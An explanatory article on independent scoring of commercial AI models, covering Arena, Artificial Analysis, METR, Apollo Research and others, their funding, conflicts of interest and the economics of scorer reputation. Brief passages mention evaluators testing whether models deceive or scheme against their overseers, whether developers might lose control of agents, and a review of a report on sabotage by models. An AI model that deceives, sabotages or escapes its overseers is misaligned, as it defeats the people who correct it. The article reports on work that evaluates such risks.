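# Independent third-party scoring of commercial AI systems and its incentive problems

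## What third-party scoring is and who does it for AI

In third-party scoring, an outside organisation tests a company's product and publishes the result, as with crash ratings for cars and hygiene ratings for restaurants. In artificial intelligence, the practice developed around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By late 2026, it ranged from free public rankings to confidential testing by government institutes.

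Buyers need third-party scoring because developers know far more about their AI models than buyers do. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed, and what it fixed or left alone before release. A hospital choosing a model knows almost none of this. Trying the product for an afternoon would not tell the hospital enough, since a model may do well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. The developer also earns more when buyers overrate its product, so its own praise tells them very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the danger adverse selection. Responsible developers carry higher costs, less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply, and buyers cannot reward the difference because they cannot see it.

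*Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough because companies may grade their own work leniently. It acknowledged that in-house testers can see the relevant material and that their methods were, at the time, more mature than those of outsiders. But it warned that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they are under pressure to publish the results. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a speech reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

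Third-party scoring involves three parties. The vendor is the company whose product is scored, which here means an AI developer and, in the older fields used for comparison, a weather forecaster or bond issuer. The scorer is the outside organisation that measures the product and reports the result. The user is anyone who relies on the score, including buyers, investors, regulators and members of the public.

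### Benchmarks, leaderboards and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, is typical. It has 100 tasks, each requiring the model to find its answer in a long document. A second language model marks the answers against a list of requirements.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of products by score, and it may combine many benchmarks. The best-known one that does is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company in San Francisco. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight.

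A leaderboard can also rank models without benchmarks. Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, invites visitors to type any request. Two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four. Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes and ranks the models by them.

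An audit is a check of a company's specific claims or practices, usually with the help of non-public information. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can cover practices that a leaderboard's test questions can't reveal, such as whether a company guards its model files carelessly or overrules its safety staff. Audits of AI developers are still rare. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They counted one review by the nonprofit METR among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR reviewed a report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had written about the risk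 of sabotage by its own models.

A score on a benchmark written by outsiders is not necessarily independent, because the vendor may have run the test itself. Vendors usually publish a table of such scores when they launch a model. In many cases they ran the tests themselves, choosing the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed for each question, and decided which results to publish after seeing them. An outsider who runs the same benchmark fixes those choices in advance and applies them to every model. Artificial Analysis, for instance, runs every model through GDP.pdf five times and through Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three times.

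In practice, these roles overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between developing a test and conducting it as sometimes blurred. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, also involves several organizations. The research institute Epoch AI developed it, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists that development among its engagements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The page also lists a 2026 FrontierMath evaluation of a mathematical assistant from Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor. A reader of a FrontierMath score therefore has to check who wrote the questions, who ran them and who paid for each step, because these may be different organizations.

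### Four questions to ask of a scorer

Much of a third-party scorer's credibility depends on how it handles payment, access, attempts to game its scores and the choice of metric, so being outside the company is not enough on its own.

Anyone can read a published score for free, so most users never pay for one. Vendors often have the money and a motive to pay for scoring, but a scorer they pay has customers who would prefer high marks.

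Access to a system limits what the scorer can find out. With black-box access, the scorer can only send inputs and read the outputs. Most AI evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues had only black-box access, the same as an ordinary customer.

Gaming means raising the score without improving the product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena, reported that a small group of vendors could test many variants of a model in private and release only the best performer. One defence is to use held-out tests, which vendors do not get to see. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved more of its index onto such tests, and in version 5.0 the tests it marks as private carry 60 percent of the weight.

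The metric is the quantity that the scorer reports, and a poor choice can make an honestly run test misleading. The Intelligence Index, for example, includes AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. If the scorer counted only correct answers, a wrong guess would score the same as no answer. Artificial Analysis therefore gives 10 percent of the index to accuracy on these questions and another 5 percent to a measure of how well the model avoids confident wrong answers.

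### Who scores AI in late 2026

Eight organisations cover most of the range of third-party AI scoring. Two are companies that publish rankings, two are government bodies, and the other four are research organisations with different ideas about what needs checking. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is included, although it does not rank products. Brundage works there, and it promotes the kind of audit that he and his colleagues propose.

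| Scorer | What it scores | Who funds it | Access it usually has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Which model's answers people prefer, in text, code, images and longer agent tasks | AI labs and other businesses that buy its evaluations; venture investors | Public models as customers see them, plus unreleased models that vendors submit under code names |
| Artificial Analysis | Ability, speed and price of models; also the clouds and chips that run them | Subscribers, buyers of custom benchmarking and advice, private investors | The same service that customers use |
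| Epoch AI | Ability of models, on its own and other people's benchmarks | Mostly philanthropic grants; also contracts, some with AI vendors | Mainly inputs and outputs; some tests by arrangement with the vendor |
| METR | What AI agents can do, and whether developers might lose control of them | Donations, none from AI companies; a small European Union contract | Models and free usage that vendors provide; joint assessments reach agents inside the companies |
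| Apollo Research | Whether models deceive or scheme against the people in charge of them | Philanthropic grants at its start in 2023 | Some models before release, with the vendor's consent |
| AVERI | No products; it works on methods and standards for audits | Donations | None as a matter of routine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities of models and the strength of their safeguards | The UK government | Models before release, by agreement with vendors |
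| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Abilities that bear on security, such as hacking | The US government | Models before release, by agreement with vendors |

Businesses run the two rankings that buyers are most likely to see, Arena and Artificial Analysis. Arena's paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and its customers include AI labs. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions at $417 a month per seat and custom work at negotiated prices. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing.

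Both companies mostly test what any customer could test. Artificial Analysis does this deliberately, because it wants to measure the service customers get, not the best a given piece of hardware could do. Arena also lets vendors test unreleased models. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a vendor may enter such a model under an anonymous label, collect at least 1,000 votes and receive the results privately.

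Nonprofit scorers also have ties to the AI industry. Epoch AI's largest supporter by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose listed grants since June 2022 come to about $48 million, nearly half of it in October 2026. But Epoch also lists model evaluations in 2025 for Google DeepMind and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It discloses all of this itself, which is more than many organisations do. Even a scorer that takes no money from AI companies can depend on them for access to the models it studies. METR takes no money from them but acknowledges making use of their "significant free tokens", the units in which vendors meter and bill the use of a model.

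That dependence grows with the depth of the work. METR needed AI companies to take part in its pilot Frontier Risk Report so it could learn how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them. METR's *Why donate?* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Government institutes have had some of the closest access. Brundage and colleagues report that a small but growing number of collaborations with these institutes have tried deeper access, for instance to internal documents and to a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. They also report that testing before release by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders can add something, but it comes from vendors who agreed to the testing. The same survey found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among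 a few developers, so a vendor with more to hide could have stayed away.

### How soon each field learns the truth

Weather forecasting and credit rating have had these problems for much longer, and they are useful comparisons because they differ so much in how quickly people discover that a score was wrong.

A weather verifier compares forecasts with what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and a rain gauge records whether it rains. One dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since three in ten such days should be dry. But one town provides 365 comparisons a year, so the verifier can soon check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days with that forecast. People can still argue about where to put the gauge and how much drizzle counts as rain. Once they settle that, the forecaster, the verifier and the public all accept the same reading,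 and anyone who doubts the verifier can redo the calculation.

A credit rating agency grades the chance that a borrower will default, or fail to repay a debt as promised. It can take years to tell whether its grades are accurate. Suppose 100 borrowers have a grade that implies a 0.2 percent chance of default per year. If the grade is right, one of them should default every five years on average. If the true chance is twice as high, two should, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Defaults also bunch together in recessions, so a lenient agency can look accurate through a long run of good years. Meanwhile, investors have bought the bonds and the agency has collected its fee, usually from the borrower whose debt it graded.

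Few users of AI scores care about the test items themselves. They read a score as a statement about something larger, and much of that can't be checked against an agreed outcome. AI scoring can still look like the quickest of the three, because a program either passes its tests or fails them and the marking takes minutes. Artificial Analysis is confident that its index compares models more usefully than any other metric in existence. That may be true, but no future event will settle it, and someone who thought coding deserved half the weight would get a different ranking from the same results. In October 2026 Arena released an Alignment Index, which HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes as a measure of how AI can deviate from human values in real use. It is hard to say what observation would show that such an index was wrong by ten points.

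Users can get closer to measuring outcomes by trying models on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. This suggests that a model can rank first and still fall short of what an employer needs. However, the result reflects one employer's judgement of its own tasks, and a law firm or a hospital might have judged the same models quite differently.

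The highest-stakes scores are the hardest to check. Suppose a scorer reports a low risk that developers will lose control of their AI agents, and a year passes without disaster. That outcome is nearly as likely if the yearly risk is one in twenty as if it is one in a thousand. By contrast, someone who makes daily forecasts can be checked against 365 outcomes in the same year.

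## The case for scorers paid by vendors and disciplined by reputation

Outcomes rarely expose a bad AI score, so something else has to keep the scorer honest. One candidate is self-interest. Vendors pay for the testing, and the scorer marks fairly because its business depends on its reputation. Much product testing already works this way. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their toasters, and shoppers still trust the UL mark. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, values the global testing, inspection and certification industry at more than $400 billion.

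AI vendors have the money for testing, and a vendor with a good model needs to convince buyers that it is good. Anjney Midha wrote in *Investing in LMArena* (2025) that "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators". He was hardly neutral, since his employer, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, was backing Arena (then called LMArena). Still, a vendor with a strong product does gain from a scorer that buyers trust.

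Vendors also want scores for their own use. Before a launch, a lab may have several versions of a model and no good way to tell which one the public will prefer. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) describes labs as needing feedback that helps them improve their models. A lab that buys a private test for this wants an accurate result, because a flattering one could lead it to release the wrong version. This is an objection to comparing vendor payment to bribery, but it applies only to private results. Once a score is public, the same lab would rather have a high one.

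Testing is also expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that models which reason at length before answering had made testing hard for startups and academic labs to afford. Arena has to pay for the answers its visitors read, and its chief executive said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, that this was the main use of the first $100 million it raised. He also said that Arena could scale only by forming a company. The growth in votes is consistent with his account: *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported just over 1.5 million when Arena was still an academic project, and by June 2026 Arena had more than 82 million.

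Such a scorer is supposed to stay honest because it has so much to lose. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) takes this argument to an extreme, claiming that accepting even a nine-figure offer from a lab for first place would destroy the entire value of the business.

### Arena as a business

Arena is the best example in support of this view because it grew so fast on vendors' money. It began in 2023 as what its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls a student project at Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web. In an early post, Arena admitted that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but was sure that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up their work.

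LMArena announced a paid service called AI Evaluations on 16 September 2025. By the time of the company's January 2026 funding round, its annualised revenue was $30 million, or about $2.5 million a month. In June, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. The University of California's own investment office was one of the two lead investors in the January round.

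This revenue is less secure than subscription revenue would be. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says customers pay by volume, so Arena earns more when they run more evaluation campaigns and collect more votes. Sacra also thinks the early revenue probably came from a few large labs and businesses. If so, losing one customer could hurt Arena, and a customer could punish it for a bad ranking simply by testing less.

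Arena's defence is that it keeps its paid work separate from the public ranking. Paying customers get detailed analysis of how people responded to their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and agreed delivery dates. The ranking of released models is free to read, and when LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to score every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Angelopoulos told Latent Space that vendors cannot pay to be added to the leaderboard or removed from it.

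The written rules partly support him. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can pause or stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends, so a vendor can't pull a model because it is doing badly. But a vendor may withdraw an unreleased model at any point, and may test several variants before choosing one to release. If a model tested before release later becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in.

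Arena has also tightened some of these rules. The 30 April 2026 version let a vendor choose a system prompt (a standing instruction that shapes all of a model's answers) for the test of its public model. The later version drops that sentence, along with a line that gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of how Arena might depart from equal treatment.

Arena does separate its rankings from the analysis it sells, but it sells that analysis to the labs it ranks, and both services use votes from the same visitors.

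### How votes become a ranking

Anyone who wants to catch Arena cheating has to know how it turns votes into scores. In its Bradley–Terry calculations, Arena works with the logarithm of each model's strength, θ. The chance that B beats A is then

P(B beats A) = σ(θ_B − θ_A), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

A threefold advantage in strength is a difference in θ of ln 3, or about 1.10, and σ(1.10) is about 0.75, or three votes in four.

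Arena finds the values of θ by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For any set of values, the method assigns each vote a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability those values gave to the visitor's choice. Suppose they gave B a 75 percent chance. The penalty is then 0.29 if the visitor picks B and 1.39 if the visitor picks A. Arena uses the values with the smallest total penalty over all the votes. It then multiplies each θ by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes the scores look like chess ratings without changing any of the predictions.

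The method can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. Suppose visitors prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by two to one. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit those results, so A should beat C in six votes out of seven. That prediction assumes that each model has one overall strength, which isn't quite true if A is good at poetry and C is good at code. Arena helps with this by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of task. It also extends the method to adjust for style, so that the look of an answer counts for less.

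Arena counts only the votes that visitors cast before they see the models' names. It shows some models more often than others, but reweights the votes so that the extra exposure doesn't bias the scores.

Outsiders can check a fair amount of this. LMArena released the code that produces its rankings as a free software package, with an example that rebuilds a ranking from public data in a few lines. But Arena overstates what outsiders can check when it claims in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". In its January 2026 funding post, LMArena counted 50 million votes over the previous months and 145,000 openly released battles, or about three for every thousand votes. That sample is large enough to test the arithmetic, but Arena chooses it, and outsiders cannot confirm that the unreleased votes would give the same order.

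### Artificial Analysis and its two kinds of customer

Artificial Analysis began in 2024 as a side project of George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, who wanted developers to have independent data on models. According to Summify's summary of an interview with the founders, its paying customers are businesses that want help choosing AI and AI companies that want private benchmarking.

Customers who subscribe in order to choose a model help keep the company independent. A bank loses money if the rankings mislead it, so it has a strong reason to leave a scorer it catches inflating vendors' scores. In late 2025 these subscriptions started at $3,000 a quarter.

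The second group, model labs, is more awkward because a lab can pay Artificial Analysis for help with a launch while the company is also ranking the model on its public site, which it typically aims to do within 24 hours of release. The company invites labs to get in touch about "private benchmarking and launch support". In a 2025 quarterly report, it advertised that support as a way to strengthen a launch with trusted metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

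The company is right to ban the sale of results, changes of method and listings, and a vendor that bought one of them would leave evidence. But the company can still have vendors as large customers. An analyst deciding whether next year's index should give more weight to coding may know which customers would benefit, even if no one has asked for anything.

### When a good name is worth enough

The reputation argument is really a claim about quantities, and a short formula shows which ones. Suppose a scorer earns a profit of π every year as long as users trust it. By inflating a score it could make a one-time gain of g. With probability q somebody catches it, and from the next year on it earns nothing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. The profits at risk are δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on for ever, which add up to δπ/(1−δ). Honesty pays if

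g ≤ q·δπ/(1−δ).

If g = 10, π = 5 and δ = 0.9, with money in millions of dollars, the future profits are worth 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45, so q must be at least 10/45, or about 0.22. A scorer in this position stays honest if it expects users to catch at least two in nine inflated scores.

The reputation argument looks even stronger for a company like Arena. Investors pay for future profits, so the October valuation of $3.1 billion roughly estimates the right-hand side of the formula before multiplying by q. If exposure would wipe out all of that value, a $100 million bribe would not be worth taking if the chance of getting caught was above 3.2 percent. A secret deal of that size would involve executives and accountants at two companies, and the chance that one of them reveals it is surely higher than that. The reputation argument therefore seems right about outright bribery.

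Reputation is a much weaker check on small favours. A scorer can help a good customer by retiring a rival's model a little early, or by adding a category in which the customer happens to do well. Either choice has a respectable explanation, so q may be close to zero, in which case even a small g makes the favour worthwhile.

Reputation is also a weaker check when the truth takes longer to come out. In the first example, suppose it comes out five years later. The scorer keeps its profits in the meantime, so the loss shrinks from 45 to about 27 in today's money, and q has to rise to 0.38. This is a problem for scores of rare dangers, which events may take many years to contradict. Impatience has a similar effect. If δ falls below two thirds, perhaps because the founders expect to sell the company soon, the future profits are worth less than 10 and the scorer gains by cheating even if it is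 certain to be caught.

The formula also assumes that a scorer loses everything once users catch it. If a scandal cost it only a third of its future profits, q would have to be 0.67. Arena's own history offers some evidence on this, though it is hard to interpret. Several researchers at the AI vendor Cohere worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 study that criticised Arena's private testing. Angelopoulos rejected the study and told Latent Space that it contained factual errors. Arena's revenue then grew to $100 million a year. Customers may have looked into the charge and thought Arena was right. Or they may not have cared much, since a lab that benefits from the rules has no reason to leave over them. In that case, the people whose trust was at stake were the visitors and readers, who pay nothing.

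Trust also changes over time, which the simple formula ignores. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) includes this in a model of credit rating agencies. Investors do not know whether an agency is committed to the truth or will lie when lying pays, and they revise their opinion as they watch what happens to the bonds it has rated. In the model, reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products bring in most of its income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

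That last result is surprising because people usually treat a long clean record as a reason to worry less. In the model, a trusted agency has little to gain from one more honest rating, while its approval is worth more to the issuer than ever. Trust then grows until it collapses when a highly rated product fails.

This result is theoretical and doesn't show whether real agencies behaved this way. But it suggests asking AI scorers what share of their income comes from the vendors they rank. By this reasoning, Artificial Analysis is safer the more it earns from subscribers, and Arena is more exposed if Sacra is right about its few large customers. A scorer that relies on the reputation argument could strengthen its case by publishing that share every year.

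### Private verifiers with a government licence

Reputation can also discipline scorers only if customers can tell good work from bad, and in AI many can't. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he feels bad for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate". A large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a few well-known firms, which rewards scorers for being famous, and fame is only loosely connected with honest testing.

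Under one proposed remedy, vendors still pay the bodies that assess them, but those bodies need a government licence. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government sets the results it wants, such as a ceiling on some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve them. Every AI company in the scheme must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that lets standards slip.

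Fathom campaigns for a similar but voluntary scheme, in which vendors seek approval from what it calls independent verification organisations. It backed a California bill, SB 813, which as introduced in 2025 would have given developers with such approval a defence in some lawsuits over harm from their models. That defence would have given vendors a reason to pay for verification that the law did not require.

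The main objection is that the vendor still picks and pays the verifier. If two verifiers hold licences and one is known to be lenient, vendors will choose that one, and the strict one will have to relax or close. Even honest verifiers would look compromised. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits, told Fathom that people will always perceive a loss of impartiality in "a pay-for-play business".

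He replies that someone has to oversee the verifiers. In established fields, accreditors check the firms that check the products, and they do not depend on the manufacturer for work. In the formula, a licence increases the loss from exposure, because a verifier that loses its licence loses its whole business at once. Inspections also raise q. If the government repeats a random quarter of all assessments and always detects an inflated one, q is 0.25, just above the 0.22 that the example requires.

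If the inspectors notice only half of the inflated assessments they repeat, q drops to 0.125 and cheating becomes profitable again. So the reply works only if the government's inspectors are nearly as good at testing AI as the verifiers they supervise. If they aren't, licensing could even do harm by giving lenient marks official approval. The large American credit rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement for decades, holding a government designation while the issuers paid them. The government would need less skill to supervise verifiers where accidents are frequent, because it could compare each verifier's approved products with the accident records. It would have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, and would have to judge the verifier's tests directly.

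## The case for scorers who take no money from vendors

Under licensing, the vendor still chooses and pays the scorer, and some evaluators and policy researchers would rather have someone else pay. That would reduce g, the one-time gain from inflating a score in the earlier formula, to nearly zero, so honest scoring would depend less on the chance of getting caught.

The main worry about vendor-paid scorers is bias rather than bribery. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, "conscious or unconscious bias" in the client's favour can emerge. Unconscious bias is the harder problem for a system based on reputation, because scorers who don't know they are biased don't weigh the gain against the risk. Suppose a scorer marks 200 answers, 40 of them borderline. A neutral marker passes 20 of the 40. A marker who hopes the client does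 well passes 24, and could defend every one. This raises the client's score by two percentage points, which may be enough to change the order near the top of a ranking. Automatic marking doesn't fully solve this, since somebody still has to decide whether a failed run was the model's fault or a technical glitch that justifies a rerun.

A vendor that pays its scorer can also choose not to renew the contract, so the scorer is under pressure even if the vendor never complains or makes a threat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to the paper, Andersen saw signs of fraud and ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Much of the money at stake came from consulting rather than the audit, so a scorer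 that charges nothing for the score could face the same pressure if it sells the vendor something else.

Even an unbiased scorer has trouble proving that it is unbiased if vendors pay it. Suppose half of all models are safe, an honest scorer always gets the answer right, and a compromised scorer passes everything. A user thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a particular scorer is compromised. Out of 100 models, the user should expect the 50 safe ones to pass, along with 15 of the unsafe ones. The user should therefore put the chance that a passed model is safe at 77 percent, even if this scorer is honest and every model it passes is safe. A scorer can lower the user's 30 percent estimate by refusing vendors' money, and outsiders can check that refusal, at least in part, from the scorer's accounts.

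### What METR and AVERI do about money

METR has the strictest funding rule of the well-known AI evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models). The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said it would take money from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

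METR uses the free tokens it gets from vendors for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so the vendors are covering part of its ordinary running costs. It promises to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest, such as shares in a lab, where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. It also names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't list how much they gave, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

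AVERI doesn't score products, so its position matters mainly as advice to the auditors it hopes to see. In a paper led by AVERI, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction. They don't call for a ban on vendor payment.

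Other nonprofits have set different limits. Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that builds tools for overseeing AI, allows itself to sell evaluations to AI developers if both sides disclose the payment, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also reports that in 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal gifts. METR would have refused that money. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but more than a third of its revenue came from people who may well lose money if their employer gets a bad report. The figures also cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so a gift from someone who had left the month before would not be counted.

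Apollo Research rejects the idea that taking no payment is the ideal. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like other kinds of testing. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and, outside those contracts, any grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. This makes some sense, because a fee for defined work is easy to see and to compare with what others charge, whereas a free supply of tokens has no obvious price or end date. However, the client is still free to leave under this policy.

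### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

Evaluators with such different rules have nevertheless agreed on a common minimum. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate their standards: Transluce, METR, AVERI, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, a Princeton University group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Transluce chairs it. The forum had twelve members by late November 2026, according to Bak-Coleman's highly critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026).

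The Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), is dated 4 December 2025 in Transluce's *Governance* listing. It runs to about 19 pages, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The clauses on money and conflicts are fairly short. Section 2.2 requires that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and one checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the vendor or a direct competitor.

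SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says in a published account that it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. It discloses which versions of a model it could use and says publicly if its access was too limited. A developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable results.

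AEF-1 does not forbid vendors from paying scorers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test, which it considers consistent with the standard because the money never depends on the result. The standard covers vendors' control over scorers but mostly not scorers' financial dependence on vendors. A scorer that got 80 percent of its income in flat fees from one lab could argue that the lab had no financial control over it. Whether that argument would succeed depends on how strictly one reads "control", and the scorer fills in its own checklist.

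The Forum later asked for more in a September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company with access like that of its senior staff. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) calls for evaluators who have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and whose funding continues after an unflattering report. The first condition would cover a case like Arthur Andersen's. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis signed the letter in a personal capacity, though his company might fail the first condition if its sales to labs count as significant.

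Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published in December 2026, identifies gaps in AEF-1. One is that section 2.2 bars the vendor under test from controlling the assessor but doesn't bar the vendor's rivals from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as an embedded assessor, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment because of it. Medical guideline panels are stricter. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

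### Six other payers

If vendors don't pay the scorer directly, somebody else must, and each alternative gives a different party the power to choose or drop a scorer. Most of the options below come from a list by Brundage and colleagues. The biases in the last column are mostly inferences from who holds the money, since few of these arrangements have been used in AI for long.

| Payer | Who chooses the scorer | Who can withdraw the money | Likely new bias |
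| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor | Towards the risks the donor worries about |
| Pooled fund from labs | The fund's administrators | Each lab, for its own share | Towards methods that the labs as a group can accept |
| Industry levy | The industry body or agency that runs it | Lawmakers, or the industry body's members | Towards established vendors, if they run it |
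| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, or a vendor that changes insurer | Towards losses that the policy covers |
| Regulators | The regulator | The government or legislature | Towards official priorities, and against faulting past approvals |
| Downstream buyers | The buyers or their association | The buyers | Towards their own uses of AI, and against free publication |

Philanthropy already pays for much of the work, but the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to test frontier AI for safety. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the system they think is needed. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal for donations, presents gifts partly as temporary support on the way to a sustainable business and partly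 as a lasting subsidy for public-interest work that the market would not reward.

Donors also have their own aims. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began inviting proposals for tests of AI agents in November 2023, and in a later round it asked specifically for tests relevant to global catastrophes. British and American government institutes then used several of the benchmarks from the first round to examine models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. One donor's priorities therefore had some influence on what two governments measured. The donor may have picked the right risks, and this influence is not a bias in favour of vendors, but someone more worried about unfair hiring software or bad medical advice has reason to object. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could neglect the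 harms that affect people most.

In a pooled fund, labs contribute money and someone else decides how to spend it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That comes to about $10 million a year for a company that spends $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. They compare these amounts to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, pick the assessors, and rotate them so that none stayed with one company for too long.

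When labs pay into a shared fund, no lab can punish a scorer on its own. Suppose four labs pay equal shares and one leaves after a bad report. The fund loses a quarter of its income, but the scorer that wrote the report need not lose anything if the administrators continue to support it. If all four labs dislike the same scorer, however, the administrators may find it easier to hire another. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 to support research and independent evaluations, is a small precedent. A Frontier Model Forum announcement, copied on the Longterm Wiki, puts its size at just over $10 million. That is about what Koivula and Tlaie would ask one company to pay in a year.

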